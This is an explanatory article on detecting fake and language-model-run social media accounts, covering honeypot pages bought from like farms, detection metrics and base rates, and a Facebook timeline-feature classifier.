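# Honeypot pages and timeline features for detecting fake accounts run by language models

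## Fake accounts and how their detection is measured

Social media platforms host many fake accounts. Some sell likes and followers, while others run scams or push political messages under invented names. Platforms and researchers look for them with detectors, programs that score how suspicious each account looks. One line of this research began on Facebook in 2014, when researchers set up honeypot pages (decoy pages with no real content, so that anyone who engages with them becomes a suspect) and paid for likes. They then studied the timelines of the accounts that liked the pages. A timeline is the sequence of posts, shares and comments visible on an account. The writing was thin and repetitive enough for a classifier, a program that learns to sort items from labelled examples, to recognise it. Large language models can now fill a timeline with varied, fluent posts at very little cost, and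 it is unclear how much of the Facebook method still works.

### Inauthentic accounts and bots

An inauthentic account misleads others about who runs it or why it acts. A person, a script or a model may operate it, and it need not carry a false name. Someone who likes pages for money from a real profile misleads other users about the reason for the like. A political persona misleads them about identity: among the networks in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) is an Iranian one that posted as fake political scientists. (Meta owns Facebook and Instagram.)

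The word "bot" refers to automation, which is separate from whether an account is fake. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, use it for fully automated accounts. To test a bot detector, they gathered 935 Twitter bots, most of which were openly labeled "bot" and many of which had public code. These accounts are automated but honest, while the paid liker is neither automated nor honest. Some accounts are run by a person for part of the day and by software for the rest, so whether they are automated has no good yes-or-no answer.

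Platforms use yet other definitions. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy covers networks of accounts and pages under common control that set out to deceive Meta or its users, or to evade its rules. Under the definition in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, however, a personal profile that somebody made for a pet is a fake account. Any published count of "fake accounts" therefore depends on the definition used, and Meta's count includes some harmless profiles.

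### What like farms sell

A like farm is a paid service that supplies likes, followers or comments from accounts with no interest in the content. De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues (2014) explain in *Paying for Likes?* that the number of likes on a Facebook page had become a measure of its popularity and profitability, so a business with a small audience had a reason to buy likes.

Likes were inexpensive when the same group bought them for its decoy pages in March 2014. A thousand likes from users anywhere in the world cost between $14.99 and $70, and a thousand from users in the United States cost between $59.95 and $190. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version of the study, lists these prices. The cheapest seller promised delivery within three days, while the most expensive took fifteen days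 and advertised its likes as "100% real".

That slogan may have been partly true. Like farms use fake accounts, stolen accounts, and real users who accept payment for what their accounts do. Some farms in the study seemed to run on scripts, while the most expensive one may have had people operating its profiles. A test for automation would miss the paid user, and a test for false identity would miss both the paid user and the stolen account. Ikram and colleagues instead counted a like as fake if its aim was to manipulate a page's popularity.

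### Three degrees of language-model use

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It writes by repeating this prediction, and because it can choose among several likely words each time, the same instruction can produce many different posts.

In the lightest use, a person asks a language model for a post, reads the result and publishes it by hand. Many honest people do this, for instance to write in a second language. The model affects only the wording of the account's posts.

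An operator can set the topics and schedule, have a model write the posts, and have a script publish them without anyone reading them first. The text can be specific to the account. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had a model describe a real Reddit or Telegram user from up to ten of that user's past conversations, then had a model write the reply that user might have posted in a given thread. The researchers placed each imitation where the real user had replied, so the model did not choose the thread.

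Besides writing posts, an agent also reads a feed and decides what to like, share or answer. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) simulated part of the messaging service Telegram with agents that chose which messages to forward. It set the rates of posting and forwarding from real data because the model did not reliably follow instructions about how often to act. A language model can therefore choose an account's actions while a script sets their timing, which matters for detecting such accounts by when they act.

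An LLM-operated account is one whose posts, and sometimes whose choice of actions, come from a large language model. Such an account is not necessarily inauthentic, since a news-summary account may state plainly that a model writes it. Inauthentic accounts also do not require a language model, and the like farms of 2014 did not use one. Detecting machine-written text, however accurately, therefore does not establish whether an account is inauthentic.

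### Precision, recall and the base rate

The base rate is the share of fake accounts in the population an analyst is searching. In an invented set of 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are fake and 950 genuine, the base rate is 5%. This is realistic for Facebook. In *Report March 2026* (2026), a filing under the European Union's disinformation code, Meta estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of worldwide daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth.

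Suppose a detector scores all 1,000 accounts and the analyst sorts them into four bands, from most to least suspicious. The percentages in each row show the result of flagging every account in that band and the bands above it.

| Score band | Fake accounts | Genuine accounts | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10 | 20 | 20% | 2% | 33% |
| High | 35 | 75 | 90% | 10% | 32% |
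| Middle | 5 | 190 | 100% | 30% | 15% |
| Low | 0 | 665 | 100% | 100% | 5% |

If the analyst flags the two upper bands, the list has 140 accounts. Recall is the share of fake accounts that are on the list, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that are on the list, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of the list that is fake, here 45 of 140, or 32%. About two-thirds of the flagged accounts are therefore genuine, even though the detector flags only a tenth of all genuine accounts. Flagging only the top band barely improves precision, since 20 of its 30 accounts are genuine.

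Unlike these three measures, ROC-AUC does not depend on where the analyst draws the line. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the line moves. It equals the probability that a random fake account scores above a random genuine one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The invented set contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one fake and one genuine account. The detector's AUC on them is 0.94, which most readers would take for an excellent result.

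The area under the ROC curve is so high because of the bottom row. Every fake account outranks all 665 genuine accounts in the lowest band, and those comparisons make up 33,250 of the 47,500 pairs. They are easy to get right, and they involve genuine accounts that the analyst will never open. The 95 genuine accounts near the top cause the false alarms, but they have little effect on the total because they are only a tenth of the genuine accounts.

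The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used software library, defines average precision (*average_precision_score*) as a weighted mean of the precision at each threshold, where the weight is the gain in recall since the previous threshold. For the table this gives 0.2 × 0.33 + 0.7 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.15, or about 0.31. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) points out that the chance level of this kind of measure is the base rate, so a detector that scored accounts at random would get about 0.05. The detector in the table therefore does much better than chance, but much worse than a reader would expect from the 0.94.

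Published results show similarly large gaps between AUC and average precision. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing measures for image analysis, includes a simulation of a rare class with an AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested a detector on real Telegram data with planted campaigns of ten channels that posted their message only once a day. It had an AUC of 0.94 and an average precision of 0.32 in one case, and 0.87 and 0.18 in another. The ten channels it ranked as most suspicious included, on average, at most one from the campaign.

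Rare fakes are not enough reason to prefer average precision to the AUC, as McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. Saito and Rehmsmeier come close to the opposite view. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting one mistake, a genuine account ranked just above a fake one, raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. The same correction raises the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which average precision summarises, by more near the top. The choice between the two measures should depend on where in the ranking mistakes do the most harm. Average precision seems right for an analyst who can read only the top of a list and whose errors affect real people. Even then, it can favour improvements within groups where fakes are already common, at the expense of groups where they are rare.

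Precision itself obeys a short formula, which Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, set out:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

With a base rate of 0.05, a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, precision is 32%, as in the table. The same detector would have a precision of 90% if half of the 1,000 accounts were fake, and about 4% if five were. Its AUC would be 0.94 in all three cases, as long as the kinds of accounts stayed the same.

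Rauchfleisch and Kaiser observed this effect with Botometer, a tool that scored Twitter accounts on how much they resembled bots. About 40% of the accounts in their test set were bots, and the tool had an AUC of 0.85 and a precision-recall area of 0.77 on that set. They then resampled the data so that bots made up 15%, an estimate of their share of Twitter as a whole. The AUC stayed at 0.85, but the precision-recall area fell to 0.50.

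A detector's precision on one population is therefore a poor guide to its precision on another. Huang and colleagues give an example from finance, where a detector looked for economic announcements in jumps of stock-index futures prices. None of its detections were false on a list of dates that were all real announcements, but 82% were false on a list where about one date in ten was real. Its precision averaged 95.5% over the two lists with many real announcements, compared with 18% on the list with few.

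*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) argues that it is circular to measure the base rate with the detector and then correct for it. To turn scores into a count of bots, a researcher must pick a cut-off, which amounts to assuming a share of bots. Researchers who expect many bots will choose a low cut-off and so find many. The objection is sound when the detector's error rates in the new population are unknown, as is usual on social media. The base rate then has to be estimated another way, such as by checking a random sample of accounts by hand.

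The false-positive rate is therefore the most important number to check. At a base rate of 5%, the invented detector would have to cut its false-positive rate from 10% to about 0.5%, with the same recall, to reach a precision of 90%. Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about detecting computer intrusions in 2000, and according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still had no clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate was. Precision near 90% is attainable, at least for a company with a platform's data. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision on Facebook at around 91% at the end of the first half of 2026, though this figure covers enforcement in general, not fake accounts in particular.

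Outside researchers have trouble measuring rates this small. Ikram and colleagues reported a false-positive rate below 1% for their like-farm classifier, but each of their tests included only about 280 ordinary accounts, so a rate of 0.5% would mean one or two people wrongly flagged. They acknowledged that they had no larger dataset to check it on. Trokhymovych and colleagues, who built detectors for accounts that post machine-written text, ask that nobody use the detectors for automatic bans and that a person review each case before any punishment.

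## Honeypot pages as a source of labelled fake accounts

Training a fake-account classifier and measuring its precision and recall both require accounts already known to be fake or real. *Deep Entity Classification*, Facebook's paper on its system for finding abusive accounts, lists getting enough reliably labelled data among the main difficulties, even for a company that can see everything its users do on its platform.

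Outside researchers can label accounts in several ways, all with drawbacks. They can judge profiles by hand, but this is slow, and Lee, Caverlee and Webb (2010) write in *Uncovering Social Spammers* that patterns learned this way soon become outdated because spammers keep changing their methods. They can rely on user reports, but a group of users can agree to report somebody innocent. They can collect accounts that the platform has suspended, but a classifier trained on those will mostly learn to find what the platform already finds.

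Another detector's output is also a poor source of labels. De Cristofaro and colleagues raise this problem for CopyCatch, a Facebook tool that looks for groups of accounts liking the same pages at about the same time. Without independent labels, it was unclear whether the tool blocked all fake likes or only those that fitted this pattern.

Honeypot labels are based on contact with the decoy page, not on how suspicious an account looks, so they can cover accounts that look entirely normal.

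### The "Virtual Electricity" pages

On 12 March 2014, De Cristofaro and colleagues began promoting 13 Facebook pages, all named "Virtual Electricity". The pages had no posts or pictures. To keep real people away, their description included the sentence "This is not a real page, so please do not like it." Each page had its own administrator account and only one source of promotion, so the researchers could trace each like to the campaign that produced it.

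They bought ordinary Facebook ads for five of the pages, aimed at users in the United States, France, India, Egypt and the whole world. Each campaign could spend up to $6 a day for 15 days. They chose a mix of countries because Facebook had reported that false accounts were less common in developed markets. For the other eight pages, they bought likes from four like farms: BoostLikes, SocialFormula, AuthenticLikes and MammothSocials. They placed two orders with each farm, one for a thousand likes from anywhere and one for a thousand likes from the United States.

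Two of the eight orders failed. BoostLikes took $70 and MammothSocials $20 for worldwide likes, delivered none, and did not answer messages.

A script checked the pages for new likes every two hours during a campaign and once a day afterwards, stopping when a page had gone more than a week without a like. The researchers also collected each liker's public friend list and the other pages it liked. Facebook's reports for page owners gave the likers' ages, genders and locations in aggregate.

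The eleven working campaigns brought in 6,222 likes, 4,453 from farms and 1,769 from ads. (The text of the 2014 paper gives 6,292, but its table adds up to 6,222, the figure in the longer version.) The farms did not fill their orders precisely. AuthenticLikes delivered 1,038 likes on its American order and MammothSocials only 317. Most of SocialFormula's likes came from Turkey, even when the order specified the United States.

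For their longer study, Ikram and colleagues counted 5,616 distinct accounts behind the likes, 4,179 from farms and 1,437 from ads. Some accounts liked more than one page. They counted 5,918 likes in total, 304 fewer than the original total, and gave no reason for the difference.

A group of 213 accounts liked pages from both the AuthenticLikes and MammothSocials campaigns, and the researchers suspect that one operator ran both farms. If so, the labels come from at most three businesses, a small sample of the trade.

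### Bursts and a steady trickle

SocialFormula, AuthenticLikes and MammothSocials delivered their likes in bursts, typically within two hours. More than 700 accounts liked one AuthenticLikes page in the first four hours of the second day, and no more likes came after that. These bursts suggest that the farms ran on scripts. BoostLikes spread the 621 likes of its American order over the whole period, with no sudden jumps, and its curve of likes over time resembled those of the ad campaigns.

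The two styles also differ in the kinds of accounts behind them, as the measurements by Ikram and colleagues show.

| Source of likes | Delivery | Median friends | Friendships among likers | Median pages liked | Terminated a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoostLikes | Steady | 850 | 540 (621 accounts) | 63 | 1 |
| SocialFormula | Bursts | 155 | 50 (1,644 accounts) | 1,200 to 1,800 | 20 |
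| AuthenticLikes | Bursts | 343 | 64 (1,597 accounts) | 1,200 to 1,800 | 44 |
| MammothSocials | Bursts | 68 | 4 (121 accounts) | 1,200 to 1,800 | 9 |
| Facebook ads | Steady | 198 | 6 (1,448 accounts) | 600 to 1,000 | 11 |
| Random users | n/a | n/a | n/a | 34 | n/a |

The range of 1,200 to 1,800 covers the campaigns of all three burst farms together. The friendship columns leave out the 213 accounts shared by AuthenticLikes and MammothSocials.

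The BoostLikes accounts had far more friends among themselves than the other farms' accounts did. The true number must be higher, because only about a quarter of the BoostLikes accounts had public friend lists. Ikram and colleagues also drew a wider network that links two accounts if they are friends or have a friend in common. In this network, more than a quarter of the BoostLikes accounts belonged to a group of over ten accounts that were all linked to one another, compared with fewer than 1% of the other farms' accounts.

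These accounts could belong to real people who know each other or be fake profiles built to look that way, and it is unclear from the data which. SocialFormula's accounts, by contrast, were often friends only in isolated pairs or groups of three. The researchers guess that the farm did this so that discovering one fake would not expose the rest.

The number of pages liked separates the two styles of farm most clearly. Ordinary users in a random sample of 2,000 had liked a median of 34 pages. Accounts from the burst farms had liked dozens of times as many, probably because the farms reused them for many jobs and had them like ordinary pages as cover. The BoostLikes accounts had liked a median of 63 pages, less than twice the figure for ordinary users.

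Facebook's enforcement followed the same division. A month after the campaigns, Facebook had terminated 73 accounts from the three burst farms and one from BoostLikes. A researcher using those terminations as labels in the spring of 2014 would therefore have had one example from BoostLikes, compared with 621 from the honeypot. By the summer of 2015, 624 of the 5,616 accounts (11%) were no longer active, though this figure includes accounts that their owners had closed.

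### From a like to a label

Ikram and colleagues begin with the assumption that the farm accounts that liked their pages were either fake or real accounts that somebody had compromised. Getting from a like to the label "fake account" takes four premises:

1. An account with no outside motive would not like an empty page whose description says that it is not real.
2. The likes on a page that a farm promoted came from accounts that the farm controlled or paid.
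3. A like that a farm supplies for money expresses no interest in the page, so it is a fake like.
4. An account that gives a fake like is a fake account.

That a farm's likes are fake is close to true by definition, since manipulating a page's popularity is what the farm sells.

There is also good reason to think that the likes came from the farms. The two pages whose orders failed were just as empty and had the same notice, and they received no likes, which makes them a small accidental control. Fifteen days of advertising in the United States brought only 32 likes, so a page without ads would hardly have attracted hundreds from ordinary users. Some likes may have come from friends of the farm accounts, who could see a like on an account's profile and then like the page themselves. This is most likely for BoostLikes, whose accounts had many friends, but it probably explains no more than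 a few of its likes.

The weakest step is inferring a fake account from a fake like. If somebody steals a real person's account and uses it to like a page, the like is fake, but the owner wrote most of the posts on the timeline. De Cristofaro and colleagues mention malware and malicious browser extensions as other possible origins of fake likes, and these can also act through a person's account without their knowledge. The starting assumption allows for such accounts, since it includes the words "fake or compromised". But a classifier trained on the timelines will treat an innocent person's writing as an example of how farm accounts write, and a platform that banned every labelled account would also punish victims.

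People who willingly sell or trade their likes do not fit the assumption, and there can be a great many of them. *Measuring and Mitigating OAuth Access Token Abuse by Collusion Networks* (2017) describes websites where Facebook users exchanged likes. A member authorised a well-known app, such as HTC Sense, copied the resulting access token (a string of characters that lets an app act on behalf of an account) and pasted it into the website. The website used the tokens it had collected to like other members' posts.

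Researchers joined these networks with 22 decoy accounts and asked for likes on more than 11,000 posts over about three months. They received over 2.7 million likes from 1,008,021 different accounts, which mixed real and fake activity. The networks also used the decoys to like more than 33,000 posts by other people, so an account can like something its owner has never seen. A notice asking people not to like a page does not prevent such likes, because nobody reads it.

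Facebook treated the members as real users. Working with the researchers, it cancelled the access tokens that the decoys had exposed and left the accounts in place. Cancelling half of the tokens cut the likes that one network delivered per request from about 320 to 250, but the number rose again gradually over the following days. The researchers think that new and returning members had supplied fresh tokens, as willing participants would be expected to do. Limits and blocks on the internet addresses from which the networks sent their requests finally worked.

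How much these problems matter depends on what the honeypot label is used for. Stolen accounts and paid volunteers' accounts both count as inauthentic, at least at the moment of the like. But a labelled account may still belong to a real person, and the farm may not have produced the content on the account's timeline.

This uncertainty is greatest for BoostLikes. There is independent evidence against the three burst farms, because the researchers found that the accounts had liked a thousand pages, a trait they had not used to select them. Almost the only evidence about the BoostLikes accounts is that 621 of them liked an empty page after somebody paid $190. This strongly suggests that the likes were paid for, but it is weak evidence about the people behind them.

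The labels for genuine accounts also rest on an assumption, that randomly chosen accounts are real. Ikram and colleagues used 1,408 random Facebook accounts as their "normal" group. If 5% of those were fake, about 70 accounts were mislabelled.

### Likes from Facebook ads

Ikram and colleagues expected the ads to bring very few likes, or none, because the pages were empty. The American and French campaigns did bring few, with 32 and 44 likes. On the same budget, the Indian campaign brought 518 and the Egyptian campaign 691. The worldwide campaign brought 484, of which 96% came from India. Together the ads produced more than a quarter of all the likes.

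Farm accounts may click on ads to make their activity look more varied, as several press reports had already suggested. The accounts that liked the honeypot pages through ads had each liked hundreds of pages, far more than ordinary users, including many that the farm accounts had also liked. De Cristofaro and colleagues found no direct evidence that the likes from ads came from farms, but they argue that the vast majority were fake because the honeypot pages said openly that they were not real.

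That argument is weaker for the ads than for the farms. The notice was in English, the experiment did not record whether anybody had read it, and most of the ad likers were in India and Egypt. The likers' ages are also evidence against the four farms' accounts having clicked the ads. In all five ad campaigns, more than half of the likers were between 13 and 17, compared with 15% of Facebook users and at most 34% of likers in any farm campaign. Real teenagers who like whatever they see would produce similar data.

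Ad accounts seem to have disappeared more often than farm accounts. By the summer of 2015, 624 accounts were inactive. The researchers found 376 inactive farm accounts when they collected timelines soon afterwards, so at most 376 of the 624 seem to have come from farms. That leaves about 248 from ads, or 17% of the ad accounts, compared with 9% of the farm accounts. The difference is only weak evidence that more of the ad accounts were fake, because people also close their own accounts.

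Ikram and colleagues trained their timeline classifier with only the farm accounts as examples of fakes. This was sensible because the ad accounts could be farm accounts, careless real users or a mixture.

### Paid pages and passive profiles

Earlier decoys waited for other accounts to contact them. *Social Honeypots* (2008) reported on 51 decoy profiles on MySpace, then a leading social network, with one for each American state and one for Washington, D.C. The profiles looked like those of ordinary users, and between October 2007 and January 2008 they received unsolicited friend requests from 1,570 profiles. Lee and colleagues reused this data and also ran decoys on Twitter in August and September 2009, which gathered data on 500 users.

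The largest of these early studies shows why waiting for accounts to make contact produces poor labels. In *Detecting Spammers on Social Networks* (2010), Stringhini, Kruegel and Vigna created 900 profiles, 300 each on Facebook, MySpace and Twitter, by randomly mixing real names and ages. The profiles sent no friend requests but accepted all they received, for a year on Facebook and eleven months on the other two sites. Spammers made up 361 of the 397 accounts that made contact on Twitter, 8 of 22 on MySpace, and only 173 of 3,831 on Facebook.

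Labelling every account that contacted a decoy as a spammer would have been correct for 91% of accounts on Twitter and less than 5% on Facebook. Many Facebook users were adding strangers to look popular. Others were looking for a real person with the same name as a decoy. Once a real user had accepted a decoy as a friend, Facebook suggested the decoy to that user's friends, which led to more requests. Stringhini and colleagues had to check the profiles by hand to find the spammers, which is the work a honeypot is meant to save.

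The paid page avoids most of this because it discourages real people from coming and pays to attract suspected fake accounts. The eight farm orders cost about $570 in total and produced 4,179 labelled accounts within a few weeks, whereas the 900 passive profiles caught about 540 spammers in a year.

The two kinds of decoy also catch different accounts. A passive profile attracts accounts that look for people to contact, such as spammers, and would miss a farm account that acts only on orders. A paid page attracts only accounts for hire, from sellers the researcher has found. It would miss a political persona or a scammer who takes no outside work, which limits how much paid decoys can help against accounts run by language models.

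Each method also raises ethical problems. *Online Social Deception and Its Countermeasures for Trustworthy Cyberspace* (2020 survey) notes that decoy profiles deceive ordinary users as well as attackers. In the study by Stringhini and colleagues, more than 3,600 Facebook accounts that were not spammers sent friend requests to people who did not exist. The paid pages deceived fewer ordinary users but sent money to the farms. De Cristofaro and colleagues accepted the payments because the sums were small and they saw no other way to observe the farms. They could not ask the likers for consent, so they encrypted the data and published only totals.

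Honeypot labels also reflect the tactics spammers were using when the labels were collected. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on spammers caught by their MySpace decoys and applied it to profiles from an earlier crawl of the site. Only about 70% of the accounts it flagged were spammers, well below its results in controlled tests. They attribute this to the difference in dates, since spammers may not yet have been using the tactics that the decoys recorded. On Twitter, where the decoys came just before the crawl, 75% of the flagged accounts were spammers at first, and this rose to 82% as inspectors checked flagged accounts and added them to the training data.

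## Timeline features and the like-farm classifier

Ikram and colleagues used honeypot pages to collect a set of labelled farm accounts, then looked for measurable differences between these accounts and ordinary ones. One candidate was the other pages an account likes, because a farm reuses its accounts for many customers and the same group should therefore like many of the same pages. Facebook already had two systems that searched for such groups. The researchers turned to timelines after a test of this approach failed on BoostLikes, the farm that delivered its likes slowly.

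### Groups that like the same pages

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes the older of Facebook's two systems. It defines suspicious behaviour as at least *n* accounts all liking the same *m* or more pages, with the likes on each page falling within a fixed period. In practice, an account needs to match on only a set share of the pages.

Facebook keeps the real limits secret, but Beutel and colleagues give an example with 20 accounts, five pages and one week. Under these limits, someone with 1,000 accounts can have them all like the same four pages without being caught, but any further page can gain at most 19 of their likes a week. Spacing out the pages does not help, because the one-week window applies to each page separately. If 20 accounts like four pages together in January and a fifth together in July, CopyCatch still finds them.

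SynchroTrap, the newer system, also covers actions such as logging in and uploading photos (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014, *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*). It treats two actions as a match if they share a target or an internet address and happen close together, for example within an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions the two took. SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts above a similarity threshold and reports the large connected groups that result. In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns with more than two million accounts in total. Facebook's security team checked a sample of the accounts and confirmed that over 99% were malicious.

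A farm can avoid both systems by making its accounts behave differently from one another. Suppose two accounts each like 20 pages in a week and have only three in common, which a customer paid for. Their similarity is 3 / (20 + 20 − 3), or 8%, and it falls further with every unrelated page they like as cover. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one target without detection, but with their example values of one-hour windows over a week, that limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts.

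Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2015), in *Combating Fraud in Online Social Networks*, tested the general idea on their labelled accounts. For each farm order, they mixed the farm accounts with ordinary ones and split them into two groups based on which pages they had liked, using a co-clustering algorithm, which groups accounts and pages at the same time. On the five orders from the farms that delivered likes in bursts, the group that held the farm accounts was 86% to 98% farm accounts.

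The algorithm's precision on BoostLikes was 47%, barely above the 46% it would have had by flagging every account in the test. It put all 523 farm accounts in one group, along with 588 of the 606 ordinary accounts. BoostLikes accounts had liked popular pages such as "Fast & Furious" and "SpongeBob SquarePants", which have millions of genuine fans, and their lists of likes looked like those of ordinary accounts.

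The result shows that a list of liked pages could not separate BoostLikes accounts from ordinary ones. It does not test CopyCatch or SynchroTrap, which both depend on when each like happened. The researchers acknowledge in the 2017 version that they lacked detailed enough times to reproduce these methods. A platform that knows the exact times might do better.

Facebook's enforcement does not settle the matter either. A month after the campaigns, it had terminated only one BoostLikes account, but CopyCatch and SynchroTrap did not respond by terminating accounts. When CopyCatch catches an account, Facebook removes some of its recent likes and stops it from liking pages for a month. Accounts flagged by SynchroTrap have to solve a CAPTCHA. The mild response makes sense because many of the accounts belong to real people. Beutel and colleagues examined 22 randomly chosen clusters and found that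 all involved deception, but fake accounts were responsible for only five and malicious browser extensions for 13.

### Collecting the timelines

In August 2015, about 17 months after the campaigns, the researchers went back to the 4,179 farm accounts. They collected up to 500 recent posts from each timeline, along with each post's comments and number of likes. By then 376 accounts were inactive and 24 had hidden their timelines. Facebook also blocked the accounts the researchers were using to collect data, so they lost another 109. This left 3,670 farm accounts with about 234,000 posts. The total includes some posts twice, because an account that liked two of the pages appears under both orders.

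The comparison group was the 1,408 random accounts described earlier, which had about 35,000 posts. Farm accounts averaged about 60 visible posts and random accounts about 25. Only 53% of the random accounts had ten or more visible posts, compared with 72% of the farm accounts. For nearly half of the random accounts, then, a measurement such as average word length is based on very little text.

The 376 inactive accounts probably included some of the most obvious fakes, since Facebook had been removing accounts in the meantime. Without them, the task may have been slightly harder than it would have been in 2014.

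Text made up more than half of the posts by ordinary accounts and less than 44% of those by farm accounts, which posted more web links and videos.

### The sixteen features

A classifier needs each account as a row of numbers, called features. Ikram and colleagues computed sixteen for each timeline.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Non-lexical (4) | Average words per post; average comments per post; average likes per post; amount of re-sharing |
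| Lexical, amount of text (3) | Number of characters; number of words; number of sentences |
| Lexical, averages (3) | Word length; sentence length; number of upper-case letters |
| Lexical, percentages (3) | Punctuation; numbers; non-letter characters |
| Lexical, indices (3) | Lexical richness; Automated Readability Index; Flesch score |

The non-lexical features describe posts without detailed analysis of their language. In four of the six orders, including BoostLikes, about half of the accounts wrote ten words or fewer per text post; the corresponding figure for ordinary accounts was 17 words. More of the farm accounts' posts were also re-shares, meaning other people's posts or links to outside articles, images and videos.

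Comments and likes come largely from other people, so these two features reflect an account's audience as much as the account itself. Posts by farm accounts attracted more likes than ordinary posts did, which the researchers think may be an attempt to hide suspicious activity. The accounts from AuthenticLikes' worldwide order also attracted many more comments than ordinary users, while BoostLikes accounts attracted almost the same number.

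The lexical features cover only posts in English, which the researchers picked out with a language-detection program. Two of the three indices have simple formulas:

lexical richness = number of different words / total number of words

Automated Readability Index = 4.71 × average word length + 0.5 × average sentence length − 21.43

The comment "nice photo, very nice" has three distinct words out of four, so its richness is 0.75. Richness tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. In the second formula, word length is in characters and sentence length is in words. The Flesch score is another readability formula.

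| Accounts | Words | Word length | Sentence length | Richness | Readability Index | Flesch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 780 | 6.9 | 17.6 | 0.70 | 20.2 | 55.1 |
| BoostLikes, US | 1,330 | 5.7 | 22.8 | 0.58 | 16.9 | 51.5 |
| AuthenticLikes, worldwide | 464 | 6.2 | 13.9 | 0.59 | 14.8 | 43.6 |
| AuthenticLikes, US | 394 | 6.2 | 12.7 | 0.49 | 14.1 | 54.0 |
| SocialFormula, worldwide | 227 | 6.3 | 11.7 | 0.58 | 14.1 | 45.2 |
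| SocialFormula, US | 259 | 6.3 | 12.0 | 0.55 | 14.4 | 45.6 |
| MammothSocials, US | 1,047 | 6.1 | 17.8 | 0.53 | 16.2 | 50.1 |

This table swaps the column headings for word length and sentence length, which seem to be reversed in both versions of the study. Both list an average word length of 17.6 and an average sentence length of 6.9 for ordinary accounts. With the two values swapped, the formula gives 4.71 × 6.9 + 0.5 × 17.6 − 21.43 = 19.9, close to the printed index of 20.2. The headings as printed would give about 65. Swapping them also brings the result within 0.2 of the printed index for every farm order, and it fits the researchers' conclusion that farm accounts use shorter words.

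Their conclusion that ordinary users write more readable posts is harder to accept. It rests on these users scoring higher on both readability measures, but a higher Flesch score means easier text, while a higher Automated Readability Index means harder text, because the index estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. An index of 20 is also implausible for Facebook posts, since it would mean text suited to postgraduates. The software could have counted links or strings of symbols as long words. A classifier can still use the scores, because they only need to differ between the groups, but they are weak evidence of how well anybody writes.

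Ikram and colleagues report that posts by farm accounts have 43% fewer words than posts by ordinary accounts, which fits the difference between 10 and 17 words per post. Over a whole timeline, however, BoostLikes and MammothSocials accounts wrote more words than ordinary accounts, and only AuthenticLikes and SocialFormula accounts wrote fewer. BoostLikes accounts wrote short posts but had about 76 visible ones each, three times as many as ordinary accounts.

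Low richness is the more consistent difference, as it holds for all six orders. It is especially striking for AuthenticLikes and SocialFormula, because their texts were shorter than those of ordinary users and should have scored higher. For the two farms with longer texts, some of the gap may be due to length.

None of the sixteen features counts duplicates or compares one comment with another, or one account's text with another's, although the abstract of each version lists duplicate comments and likes among the signs of a farm account. Repetition affects the features only indirectly. Farms typically work from ready-made lists of comments, so the same words recur on a timeline and its lexical richness falls. Two accounts that posted exactly the same text would have the same lexical values, but the classifier judges each account separately and would not detect the match.

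The classifier also has no information about which words an account used. The researchers tried TF-IDF, a method based on word choice that gives a word more weight the more often it appears in one text and the fewer other texts contain it. It performed poorly, which they attribute to the posts being short.

### Results on the six orders

The classifier is a support vector machine. It represents each account as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and finds the boundary, which can be curved, that separates farm accounts from ordinary accounts with the widest possible gap. Two settings control how closely the boundary follows individual accounts and how many training accounts may fall too close to it or on the wrong side. The researchers chose these settings by trying a grid of values on the training data.

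They trained a separate classifier for each of the six orders, using 80% of that order's accounts and 80% of the ordinary accounts, and tested it on the rest. The BoostLikes test, for example, had 117 farm accounts and 282 ordinary ones. They did this three times, with the non-lexical features, the lexical features, and both together. Each cell in the table gives precision, then recall.

| Order | Non-lexical | Lexical | Combined |
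|---|---|---|---|
| BoostLikes, US | 76%, 32% | 100%, 100% | 99%, 97% |
| AuthenticLikes, worldwide | 96%, 94% | 98%, 96% | 99%, 97% |
| AuthenticLikes, US | 97%, 69% | 100%, 99% | 99%, 96% |
| SocialFormula, worldwide | 94%, 80% | 99%, 99% | 99%, 94% |
| SocialFormula, US | 96%, 84% | 98%, 87% | 99%, 93% |
| MammothSocials, US | 95%, 75% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96% |

The BoostLikes farm imitated ordinary users in its likes and in the comments its posts drew. A classifier using non-lexical features, which mainly measure activity, found only 37 of 117 farm accounts (32% recall) and wrongly flagged 12 ordinary accounts.

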